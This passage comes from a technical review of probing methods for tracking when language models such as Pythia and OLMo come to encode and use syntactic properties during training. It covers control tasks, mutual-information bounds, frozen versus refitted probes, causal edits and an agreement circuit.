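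Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task. Li and colleagues reply that the control score also depends on the model, since all three of their methods did much worse on random tags when the model's weights were random. This is a serious problem for using selectivity to choose between probes. It matters less for a checkpoint curve, where the probe stays the same and the control score shows how easily it can recover the word's identity from the states.

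The objection applies more strongly to the adapters that Matsuda and Asahara trained on OLMo-2 checkpoints. Li and colleagues note that a learned prefix acts much like an adapter. If methods that work through the model's own layers learn arbitrary labels better as the model improves, part of any rise in the adapter curve may come from a general improvement in learning from examples. Training the same adapters on random labels would show how large that part is.

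Control tasks also need adjusting for agreement. Hewitt and Liang's method suits properties of the word whose state the probe reads, but a probe at "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet" has to recover the number of "keys". Success at predicting random labels for "cabinet" would show only that the state identifies "cabinet". A closer match would give each subject noun a random label, with "key" and "keys" labelled independently, and train the probe to recover that label at "cabinet". High accuracy on this control would mean that the state at "cabinet" encodes the subject's identity as well as its number.

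### What processing cannot add

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to separating what the states encode from what the probe learns. They define probing as estimating the mutual information I(T; R) between a grammatical label T and the model's states R. This is the reduction in uncertainty that Lasri and colleagues measured, but without their restriction to linear probes.

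The earlier point that a model's states can't hold more about syntax than the sentence S does follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which says that processing never adds information. Pimentel and colleagues add one assumption, that no two different inputs ever produce exactly the same state. This is mild, because an exact match between long lists of real numbers is vanishingly unlikely. The sentence could then in principle be reconstructed from the states, and so

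I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and BERT's states hold exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. The proof doesn't depend on training, so the result holds for the random weights at step 0 and for every later checkpoint.

The proof changes what a probe curve can mean. A probe that predicts T from R with average loss H_q(T | R) yields the estimate

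H(T) − H_q(T | R) = I(T; R) − KL,

where H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the label and KL, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. From one checkpoint to the next, H(T) and I(T; R) stay the same, so the estimate can rise only if KL shrinks.

For English part-of-speech tags, Pimentel and colleagues put H(T) at 3.61 bits. Suppose that 3.5 of those bits are available from the sentence, and that a probe's loss falls from 1.0 bits at step 1,000 to 0.3 at step 10,000. The estimate rises from 2.61 bits to 3.31, but the model has gained no information about parts of speech. The probe's shortfall has dropped from 0.89 bits to 0.19 because the states have become easier to read, which is all a rising curve can show.

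Defenders of probe curves can say that the curves measure ease of extraction, since Liu and colleagues defined linguistic knowledge as information that is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction is the right thing to study. But they knew of almost no attempt to define it rigorously, and for estimating information they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. That advice doesn't suit a study of training, because a perfect probe would produce a flat line from step 0 onwards. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a partial solution, codelength, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues later plotted across checkpoints. The paper claims that codelength, unlike accuracy, needs no tuning for selectivity.

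Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks for more practical reasons. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best way to solve the task is therefore with a look-up table, so favouring selective probes means favouring probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

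"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes a different baseline, which replaces each state with a fixed vector for the word alone and measures how much the context adds. The paper tests this on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages. With fixed word vectors, uncertainty about English part-of-speech tags fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and with BERT's states it fell to 0.23. BERT beat the word vectors on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. In some of the others it did worse. The true information cannot be lower for BERT's states, so even the best probes missed some of it. On dependency labels, BERT was ahead in every language, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

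A part-of-speech curve therefore has little room to show that a model uses context, whichever baseline a researcher chooses. The fixed word vectors are convenient for checkpoint studies because they don't change while the model trains, so subtracting their score shifts the curve up or down without changing its shape. The estimate can still mislead, because its error is the difference between the two probes' shortfalls. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that this error is small only when the probe fits both tasks about equally well.

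### The untrained model and nonsense words

The untrained model is the most common baseline, but its score varies widely between setups. Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM tagged 96.3% of words correctly, while a linear probe on the random GPT-2 tagged 38.8%. The score also depends on how much labelled data the probe is trained on. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), untrained LSTMs tagged almost as well as trained ones until the researchers cut the probe's training data, which gave the trained networks a clear lead. Hewitt and Liang also found that probes trained on less data memorised less and still tagged well. A checkpoint study that uses a very large labelled set may therefore start with a high score and show little improvement as the model trains.

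Neither an untrained model nor a control task can detect a probe that relies on meaning. A probe might link "dog" to "chased" because dogs often chase things, and it would still be selective, because that knowledge doesn't help it predict the control task's random labels. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested for this by taking ordinary English sentences with known parses and replacing many of the words with invented ones that looked English and had the right endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". This kept the grammar the same and removed most of the meaning.

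*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax? Experiments with Jabberwocky Probing* tests two parsing probes on normal sentences and on grammatical nonsense sentences, after training them on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa's representations of normal sentences only. One probe recovered an average of 15.4 points fewer dependency links on the nonsense sentences, though with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The other probe was scored on how well its predicted distances between words matched distances in the parse tree. On the nonsense sentences, its lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53% with BERT and 77% with RoBERTa. With GPT-2, it scored slightly below a rule that links each word to its neighbour (0.580 against 0.584).

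Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models know less syntax than people had thought. They had too few invented words to train the probes on them, so the drop may reflect a weakness in the probes. Adding the test to a checkpoint curve would take very little extra work, because the probe already exists and only needs a second set of sentences. If the score on normal sentences rose at step 1,000 and the score on nonsense sentences only at step 5,000, the early rise would probably come from word meanings.

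### Frozen and refitted probes

Checkpoint studies usually refit the probe at every checkpoint, so the probe can adapt when the model changes how it represents the property. The probe can instead be fitted once and applied unchanged to the other checkpoints. Any rise in this frozen probe's score must come from the model, but a fall may mean either that the property has disappeared or that the model now represents it differently.

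In the earlier example, where the number signal has strength 2 and the noise has variance 1 in every direction, a refitted probe is right Φ(2), or 98%, of the time. A frozen probe at an angle φ to the current direction is right Φ(2 cos φ) of the time, which is 92% at 45 degrees and 64% at 80 degrees. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found turns of about 45 degrees between neighbouring checkpoints during the steep part of the curve. A probe fitted there and carried several checkpoints forward could score badly even if the property had become easier to decode.

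The available comparisons of this kind involve properties other than syntax. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning rewarded a language model for writing working code. A probe fitted to the original model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, about twice the drop of a probe refitted at each checkpoint, which fell to 0.792. According to the paper, this gap doesn't distinguish a change of direction from a loss of information.

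Frozen probes stay accurate for longer late in pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's benchmark performance. One fitted at step 400,000 of Apertus-8B's training still scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is consistent with the slower turning that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues saw at the end of training.

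The position of the probe also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with versions post-trained to act as assistants. When the task was to judge who wrote a text, results from probes within the text changed little after post-training. At the last position of the prompt, however, even refitted probes did worse in four of six model families on at least one collection of texts. A frozen probe for number might likewise keep working at "keys" but fail at "cabinet".

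### Predicting the states from the properties

All these baselines probe in the usual direction, predicting the property from the state. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, do the reverse. Their encoding probe predicts the model's state from a list of properties of each word or sound, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They measure how much of the variation in the states the regression leaves unexplained, then drop one group of properties, refit, and measure how much the unexplained share grows. The increase shows how much that group explains beyond the others.

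The method can show that a readable property accounts for very little of a state. Shen and colleagues tuned the speech model wav2vec2 to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers, but dropping the phonetic properties barely raised the unexplained share of the state. In a version tuned for speech recognition, the speaker's identity was readable but contributed little.

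The evidence for syntax was stronger in BERT. Dropping the syntactic properties, such as part of speech and depth in the parse tree, raised the unexplained share even when the regression still had a fixed vector for each word. The syntactic information in BERT's states therefore can't be only a by-product of word identity, although dropping the word vectors raised the unexplained share more. However, the group of syntactic properties also includes the word's position and the sentence's length, which are not strictly syntactic.

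Running the encoding probe on checkpoints would show whether syntax accounts for a growing part of the states while the ordinary probe curve rises. A syntactic property could still be important if its share were small, because one direction out of a thousand can determine the verb while explaining almost none of the variation. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational and make no causal claims for it.

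### Selectivity in checkpoint studies

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists control-task baselines first among its standards for probing research, along with causal tests and results that hold across random seeds. Checkpoint studies have mostly used other baselines, such as the untrained model or a classifier that sees only the last word before the verb. Li and Subramani report selectivity for the checkpoints they probed, but no published study appears to report it at every saved checkpoint of a run. Doing so would take modest extra computation, since each probe needs only one control probe trained on random labels. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues would have needed 5,220 linear probes instead of 2,610.

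A full set of selectivity scores would still not show whether the model uses the property, because calculating selectivity never involves the layers above the probe. At the second checkpoint of the earlier worked example, the probe would be highly selective, since the single value h reveals almost nothing about which noun the subject was, yet the model does not use h to choose the verb. Ravichander and colleagues' classifiers are close to a real example of this, because a probe could read the subject's number from them without memorising words, although their training task did not require that information.

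## Whether information becomes decodable before it has causal effect

Showing that a property becomes decodable before the model uses it requires probes and interventions on the same checkpoints. Three studies from 2026 run both, but none does so for syntax. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested how models choose between answer formats. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tested whether models keep track of word pairs listed in a prompt. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* intervened on sentences about moral and neutral actions.

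### The probe's direction in six Pythia models

Xun used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at step 1,000, at each doubling up to step 64,000, and at the final step, 143,000. All four families of tasks are controlled contrasts between answer formats. The simplest isolates the contrast itself, and the others add distracting cues, a prior preference for the wrong answer, or a related but wrong pattern. Each combination of model, checkpoint and task has three measurements:

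1. how well a linear probe reads the target variable from the residual stream;
2. how well the model's own answer score, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest other logit, reveals the same variable;
3. how much the answer score changes after an edit along the probe's direction.

The first two are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

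The edit replaces the state h with h + λŵ, where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1 and λ is the strength. Almost any edit changes the output a little, so Xun also adds random directions of the same length at the same layer. If e is the average change from the probe's direction, and the changes from random directions have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reported effect is

z = (e − μ) / σ.

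For example, if random edits change the score by 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an edit along the probe's direction raises it by 0.03, z is 3. Values of z between −2 and 2 count as no effect.

Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 on. The other two measures behaved very differently, as the table shows for two of the models.

| Training step | 2.8B, answer score (AUROC) | 2.8B, edit (z) | 12B, answer score (AUROC) | 12B, edit (z) |
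|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.534 | −2.68 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.517 | −2.48 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.519 | 0.00 | 0.632 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.621 | −0.91 | 0.561 | 2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.687 | 0.75 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.791 | 0.72 | 0.752 | 1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.857 | 0.45 | 0.815 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.968 | −0.56 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

Across all six models, the edit had no effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. About two of the 48 would fall outside the range by chance alone. Four of the five exceptions were negative, meaning that pushing the state towards the right answer made that answer less likely, and all four came in the first 2,000 steps. The positive exception, in the 12B model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

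Xun preregistered two tests, and both were inconclusive. One looked for a shift in onset with model size and found a slope of 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. The other looked for steady progress during training. Three model sizes gave the same result and three were inconclusive, so there was no majority, and one of the three conclusive results depended on a confidence interval that excluded zero by about six trillionths. The paper explains these failures by proposing that readability, behaviour and causal effect develop at different speeds, so this idea is closer to an exploratory finding than to a confirmed prediction.

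A smaller replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 found weaker effects in the same direction. The preregistered rules allowed a verdict of at most "weak" when fewer than three model sizes were tested.

### Why a null result at the probe's direction is weak evidence

In *Lagged Coupling*, no edit works on any model by the end of training. The data therefore contain no onset of causal effect, so they can't establish the lag claimed in the paper's subtitle, "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal".

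The table also shows that a null result doesn't mean the model ignores the information. At the last checkpoint of Pythia-2.8B, the model's answer score predicts the target variable with an AUROC of 0.968, so the network must carry that variable to the output. Yet adding the probe's direction at the same checkpoint had no detectable effect. Either the edit missed the route that the model uses or it was too weak to disturb it, and either could also explain the null results at step 1,000.

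The effects were small. At strength 1, no edit along the probe's direction changed the answer score by more than 0.016 logits, a change of under 2% in the odds, while a typical random edit in the 12B model changed it by about 0.033. In CausalGym, swaps along a linear probe's direction in the finished Pythia-1B changed the log odds by 3.66 on average. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of edit. A CausalGym swap moves the state by the difference between two real sentences, whereas Xun used the same range of strengths at every checkpoint. In the 12B model, the typical size of the state's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so an edit of length 1 went from about 26 times the usual size to less than half of it.

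Xun replies that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested. This reasonably answers the objection that the edits were too weak, but they may still have pointed in the wrong direction. Xun defends the simple edit as a test of whether a direction that works for decoding information also works for editing the model's activations. The null results are useful evidence on that question, and they count against treating high probe accuracy as proof that the probe's direction can control the model.

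Work on fully trained models gives two reasons why such an edit can fail. The first is that a probe can pick up directions that later computation barely responds to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measured which directions in a layer most influence later computation and trained probes restricted to them. These probes detected concepts about as well as ordinary ones, but steering with them worked better, by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. DAS also makes use of this difference between directions, since it chooses its direction by the effect on the output.

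The second reason is that later layers may undo an edit. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at one layer worked at that layer, but the effect vanished a few layers later and the model's behaviour did not change. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. With edits to a single layer, as in Xun's experiment, we can't tell whether later layers undid the edit or the model never used the information.

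The study also can't show when decodability began, because the probes were already at their ceiling at the first checkpoint. In Pythia-410M, the number probe's score rose fastest near step 297, so a checkpoint grid that begins at step 1,000 would miss the whole rise for agreement. The paper reports no selectivity, so a probe might reach 0.990 by recognising words in the prompt, which needs very little training. *Lagged Coupling* is a single-author preprint, and its code is due for release only with the final version.

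### Duplicate weights in Pythia-2.8B

Before using any checkpoint, Xun computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and required every training step to have a different one. This check found that one widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights in files for different training steps. A report on the GitHub page of EleutherAI, the group that released Pythia, describes the same fault for steps 0 to 6,300. Xun switched to an undamaged version, and *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* left the 2.8B model out.

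The fault would flatten a probe curve over the period in which Pythia-410M learned agreement, because a probe run on identical files gives the same score at every step. A researcher might then conclude that the property had become decodable before training properly began, or that it developed unusually late. The files load normally and have the expected size, so a researcher would have to compare their contents to find the problem.

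### Repairs with the true answer and with the probe's answer

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* studies binding, the ability to keep associated items together. A prompt might list pairs such as "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", continue with distracting text, and end with "The task for lock is:". The model is correct if it gives "balance" the highest logit among the possible answers. With six pairs in the prompt, picking a listed answer at random is correct 17% of the time. On 400 prompts, Pythia-1.4B got 70 (17.5%) correct at step 1,000 and 128 (32%) at the end of training.

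The researchers took the prompts that a checkpoint answered wrongly and tried to correct the answers by editing the residual stream at the last position. They used the probe's weights to construct a vector half as long as the state, pointing from the model's wrong answer towards a target answer, and added it to the state. In one version the target was the true answer, and in another it was the answer the probe decoded. A third version used a random vector of the same length.

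| Model | Step | Wrong answers | Repaired with the true answer | Repaired with the probe's answer | Repaired with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| | 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| | 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| | 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
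| | 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

In Pythia-1.4B, an edit at the probed layer that aimed at the true answer could already produce it four times out of five by step 8,000. Repairs that aimed at the probe's answer improved gradually over the whole of training, but much of their later growth could come from the probe choosing better targets rather than from the model becoming more steerable.

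The researchers don't claim this, because the two versions are identical whenever the probe decodes the true answer, and they saved only totals rather than results for each prompt. They therefore can't calculate how often the probe was wrong or how often an edit towards a wrong target happened to succeed. The edited layer and the set of wrong answers also change between checkpoints.

Counting only the answers that steering corrects also leaves out the right answers it makes wrong. At step 8,000, probe-guided steering lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy over all prompts from 25.5% to 23.8%, but at the final step it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. Neither result shows that the unedited model uses the steering direction.

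### Why a wrong answer doesn't prove lost information

At the end of training, the probe decoded the right answer on 225 of the 272 prompts that Pythia-1.4B got wrong in one set. The researchers do not infer a readout bottleneck from this, in which the information reaches the last layer but is lost when the model converts the state into logits. Their reason is that a probe reads the whole state, while the model's answer is only the token with the highest logit.

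Their counterexample has two possible answers, 0 and 1, which are equally common. Let Z be the right answer, let the state R equal Z, and let the logits be

S = (0, Z − 2).

The second logit is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. It is always lower than the first logit, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe of the state gets Z right on all of these errors, but so does a classifier given the two logits, because the second logit differs between the two values of Z. The logits therefore keep the information about Z, and the model makes these errors because it is biased towards answering 0.

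The same can happen with agreement. Suppose that the logit of "is" is always 0, and that the logit of "are" is −2 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one. The model always prefers "is", so its accuracy on minimal pairs is zero. Yet copying the state from the plural sentence into the singular one raises the model's preference for "are" by 1 logit. This is the direction grammar predicts, so the model uses the subject's number by this report's definition.

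Early in Pythia's training, the models that Yao and colleagues tested favoured the singular verb whatever the subject. The subject's number may already have affected the verb at that stage, but too weakly to overcome this bias. If so, agreement accuracy dates the models' use of number too late. This could explain part of the gap of about a thousand steps that Wang and colleagues found between the number probe and the model's agreement accuracy. Only an intervention whose effect is measured in logits could show whether it does.

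A fair test for a readout bottleneck compares a classifier that reads the final state with one that reads the logits of the possible answers. In the binding study's test on Pythia-1.4B's wrong answers, the two classifiers' losses differed by 0.007 at the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162, so the state had no detectable advantage. At step 1,000 the logit classifier did much better. The state classifier must have been poorly fitted there, since the logits are computed from the state and can't contain more information. Both classifiers were trained on 20 examples per answer and tested on a new prompt template, and neither came close to the best possible performance.

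### Fragility and causal tracing in OLMo

Probe accuracy is also limited as a measure for studying training because it soon stops rising. In OLMo-2 1B, a probe that separates moral sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman", reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed there for the next 32,000 steps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* therefore adds random noise to the states and records the smallest amount that brings the probe's accuracy below 60%. A representation is fragile if a little noise is enough.

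In the earlier worked example, where the signal has strength a and the noise has variance 1, adding noise with standard deviation σ reduces the probe's accuracy to Φ(a/√(1 + σ²)). If a is 2, accuracy is 98% without extra noise and falls below 60% when σ reaches about 7.8. If a rises to 4, accuracy without extra noise rises by only two points, to nearly 100%, but the σ needed to bring it below 60% doubles to about 15.8. Fragility can therefore show that a signal is getting stronger after accuracy has reached its ceiling. It does not measure use, because the formula does not include w, the weight that the later layers give to the signal.

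Fragility also depends on the scale of the states. If training doubles every number in the state, the critical noise doubles too, although the property is no easier to separate. In OLMo-2 1B, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but nearly all of this apparent increase in fragility came from scale. After rescaling each layer to the same typical size, the values were 13.8 and 15.0.

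The paper's causal evidence comes from a different model, OLMo-3 7B, at three checkpoints. The paper used causal tracing, which disrupts the input, restores part of the internal state from an undisturbed run, and measures how far the output recovers. The average effect was 0.01 at step 0, 7.84 at step 705,000 and 7.95 at step 1,413,814. By mid-training, probes scored close to 100% in many layers.

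These figures can't show whether decodability or causal effect came first, because both changed during the 705,000 steps between the first two checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, the causal effect was strongest in layer 0 and the probe did best in layer 10 of the 32. The paper suggests that the model may store and use the information in different layers. But the effect may be strongest in layer 0 only because restoring the state close to the input undoes the disruption before it spreads. The paper also calls the analysis uncontrolled and exploratory.

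The same study uses a syntactic probe to separate grammatical sentences from ones with misplaced words or agreement errors. The probe's average accuracy in OLMo-2 1B first passed 70% at step 6,000 and ended at 77%, compared with 59% for a classifier based only on which words occur. The study ran no intervention on syntax.

### The missing experiment on syntax

No published study appears to combine probing with erasure or counterfactual edits of the same syntactic property at successive checkpoints. Arora and colleagues measured the effect of swaps at several checkpoints but did not report the probes' accuracy. Sharma and colleagues followed their bracket-depth probe through training but report edits only for trained models. The minimal pairs that Yao and colleagues built for agreement across a prepositional phrase would work for both probing and editing.

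The closest syntactic evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who measured how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in the state along the probe's directions. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the state and calculated the share of its squared length that lies along those directions. They then divided this share by the share expected for random directions and took the base-2 logarithm. Concept Energy is the result minus the same value for a control probe trained on random labels.

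A number probe in Pythia-410M has one direction out of 1,024, so its expected share is about 0.1%. A share of 0.4% would give a value of about 2. If the control probe's direction had a share of 0.2%, its value would be about 1, and the Concept Energy would be the difference, 1.

Concept Energy, which is computed from gradients, is closer to measuring use than a probe's score is. In the worked example, the gradient with respect to h is proportional to w, so it would be zero at the second checkpoint, where the number signal is strong but the later layers ignore it. For agreement in Pythia-410M, Concept Energy first peaked near step 357, less than half a checkpoint interval after the probe's selectivity rose fastest, and the researchers treat the two events as simultaneous. The model's accuracy on agreement rose fastest about a thousand steps later.

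The loss's sensitivity to number may not reflect the choice of verb, because the gradients come from predictions at random positions in encyclopedia text, most of which have nothing to do with agreement. The loss could be sensitive to number because number helps to predict a pronoun, or because the probe's direction also encodes other information. Wang and colleagues state that Concept Energy does not measure causal reliance. If the sensitivity did reflect the choice of verb, decodability and use would begin almost together, and the later jump in accuracy would come when the signal became strong enough to decide the answer.

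### Evidence for the reverse order

A model could also come to use a property before a linear probe can decode it, for example if it first stores the property nonlinearly. Xun reports no case of causal effect preceding readability, but the design could hardly have found one because the probes were already at their ceiling at the first checkpoint. The finding that all 11 cases followed the expected order is also weak evidence, because the paper defines these cases as ones "whose milestones activate in the canonical order".

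The binding experiment comes closer to showing the reverse order, in which information has a causal effect before it is decodable. At step 8,000, Pythia-1.4B answered 298 prompts wrongly. Edits towards the true answer corrected 239 of them (80%), while edits towards the probe's answer corrected 56. The two edits are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 239 − 56 = 183 prompts and right on at most 115 (39%). In a separate set at the same step, the probe decoded the right answer for 23% of the wrong answers, not much more than the 17% expected from guessing among the listed answers.

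In the terms of the worked example, w had grown before a. The later layers already responded to the direction that encodes the answer, but the state did not yet reliably contain the right answer. The edit supplied that information, so this is not a case of the model using information that a probe can't find. But because the capacity to respond can come first, a probe curve may rise last, when a route that already works starts to receive the right input. The same study also tested whether probe accuracy and the model's own accuracy begin to rise at different times. The estimated difference was about 15% in training steps, with an interval that included zero, and the probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint.

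Causal effect can also appear early with the wrong sign. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". At step 2,000, Pythia-160M preferred "Mary" to "John" in only 32% of prompts. Replacing the state at the second "John" with one from a prompt that had "Alice" there raised the average preference for the right name from −0.75 to 0.20 logits. In the finished model, the same replacement lowered it from 3.79 to −0.33. The output depended on that state at both checkpoints, but early on the state made the answer worse. They ran no probe, so the result doesn't show when the information became decodable. It suggests that the harmful early edits in *Lagged Coupling* may not all be noise, and that a causal effect marks the start of use only if it has the predicted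 direction.

The only available hint that syntactic properties might have causal effect before they become decodable comes from Concept Energy. Wang and colleagues studied 12 lexical, syntactic and semantic properties, and found that Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of them in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-1B, only one of the four syntactic properties, dependency length, followed this pattern. The two events coincided for dependency relations and parse tree depth, and the peak came slightly later for parts of speech. The order also depends on which Concept Energy event is compared. The step by which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before the steepest rise in decodability for only four of the 12 properties in each model, coincided with it for five and came later for three.

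## Whether reliance on syntax begins at one moment

Dating the start of a model's use of syntax makes sense only if the model starts once and then continues in much the same way. All three positions depend on this assumption. It can be tested for subject-verb agreement, because Yao and colleagues measured which neurons and attention heads the choice of verb depends on at successive checkpoints of Pythia-1B and of ten training runs of Pythia-410M.

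Judged by accuracy, reliance on syntax seems to begin at one moment, because subject-verb agreement accuracy in the 410M runs jumped between steps 512 and 2,000 and did not improve after that. By the end of training, the runs' median accuracy had fallen from 96.9% to 91.7%, and Pythia-1B's from 99.0% to 94.8%. The final models' errors came from sentences in which the noun between the subject and verb differed in number from the subject.

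### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues built pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors" from 16 nouns for people and six prepositions. One sentence of each pair is the base b and the other is the source s. The agreement gap is

G_b = average of log [p(verb that fits b | b) / p(verb that fits s | b)].

G_s is the same average when the model reads s instead of b, so a model that agrees correctly has a positive G_b and a negative G_s. The researchers then intervene on a component C, which can be one head or a set of neurons, and calculate

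Necessity = (G_b − G_avg) / G_b

Sufficiency = (G_b − G_swap) / (G_b − G_s).

G_avg is the gap after mean ablation, which replaces C's activations with their average over many sentences. This removes what they encode about the particular subject. G_swap is the gap after an interchange intervention, which copies C's activations from the source. A necessity of 100% means the model has no preference left without C. A sufficiency of 100% means copying C alone changes the model's verb preference as much as changing the subject would.

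In the finished Pythia-1B, G_b is 3.48 and G_s is −3.48. Mean-ablating a single attention head lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head is (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48 = 67% necessary. Copying the head's activations from the source changes the gap to −1.25, so the head is 68% sufficient.

Half the base sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so a constant preference for singular verbs does not affect the gap. Unlike accuracy on minimal pairs, the gap could show that a model was already using number, even if too weakly to change its answers. But Yao and colleagues report no head scores for checkpoints before step 1,000 because the gap there was close to zero, so any such effect must have been small.

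### Changes after accuracy settled

To count the neurons that matter, Yao and colleagues ranked all feed-forward neurons at the subject's position by multiplying each one's activation by the gradient of the gap. They estimated the smallest number of top-ranked neurons with necessity and sufficiency of at least 50%. The table shows this number for Pythia-1B, along with scores for three attention heads. L15H7 is head 7 in layer 15, the last layer, since numbering starts at 0. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency, in percent.

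| Training step | Subject neurons needed | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | not given | 42.5 | 48.4 | under 2 |
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

At step 1,000, two heads in the last layer carried most of the number information to the verb. L13H7 gradually replaced them and had the highest score by step 18,000, long after accuracy had settled. But all 21 neurons needed at step 18,000 were among the 42 needed at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Yao and colleagues blocked one head at a time to see which head the neurons' effects passed through, and found that the route had shifted from L15H7 to L13H7.

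This change could make a probe's results misleading, as could the rerouting of negation that Arora and colleagues saw. The early heads move number information to the position before the verb only in the last layer. A layer-14 probe at that position might therefore find little of it until L13H7 had taken over, which would make agreement seem to begin thousands of steps too late.

The 410M runs also needed fewer neurons as training went on, with a median of about 470 at step 2,000 and about 20 at step 18,000. However, four of the ten runs needed more neurons at the end of training than at step 18,000. In six runs, the leading head at the end differed from the one at step 2,000, and no run kept the same top three heads.

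One of the four runs had a spike in its training loss around step 83,000. Its accuracy on agreement held up, but none of the 12 neurons it needed at step 50,000 was among the 30 it needed at the end of training. This run seems to have begun relying on grammatical number twice, with different neurons each time.

The falling counts could partly be an artefact, since more neurons would be needed to reach 50% if the method ranked them poorly at early checkpoints. Yao and colleagues checked a second ranking method on Pythia-1B. With either method, the 16 highest-ranked neurons supplied 11–18% of the available effect at step 2,000 and 52–66% at the end of training. The mechanism therefore seems to have become more concentrated, although the two methods are closely related.

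### The final circuit in Pythia-1B

For the fully trained Pythia-1B, the researchers assembled a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out the task, from attention head L13H7 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. L13H7 carries this signal to the position before the verb, mostly along a single direction of its output, which the researchers located with distributed alignment search (DAS). The other eight neurons act at that position and raise or lower the scores of particular verb forms. Five of these eight work against agreement, and ablating them widened the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect verb forms by about 25%.

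The circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Using the head and all the feed-forward layers along the same route raises these figures only to 83% and 88%, although those layers contain about 6,000 times as many neurons. Most of the agreement signal on this route therefore passes through very few parts.

The circuit's sufficiency was between 78% and 89% on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and sentences from Wikipedia. It was 85% when a phrase like "In the park" came first, so the circuit does not simply use whether the first noun is singular or plural. But an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", lowered it to 42%. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim that the circuit is complete. They also ran these generalisation tests only on the final circuit, so the heads that mattered at step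 1,000 might not have generalised to these sentences.

### Stable procedures with changing parts

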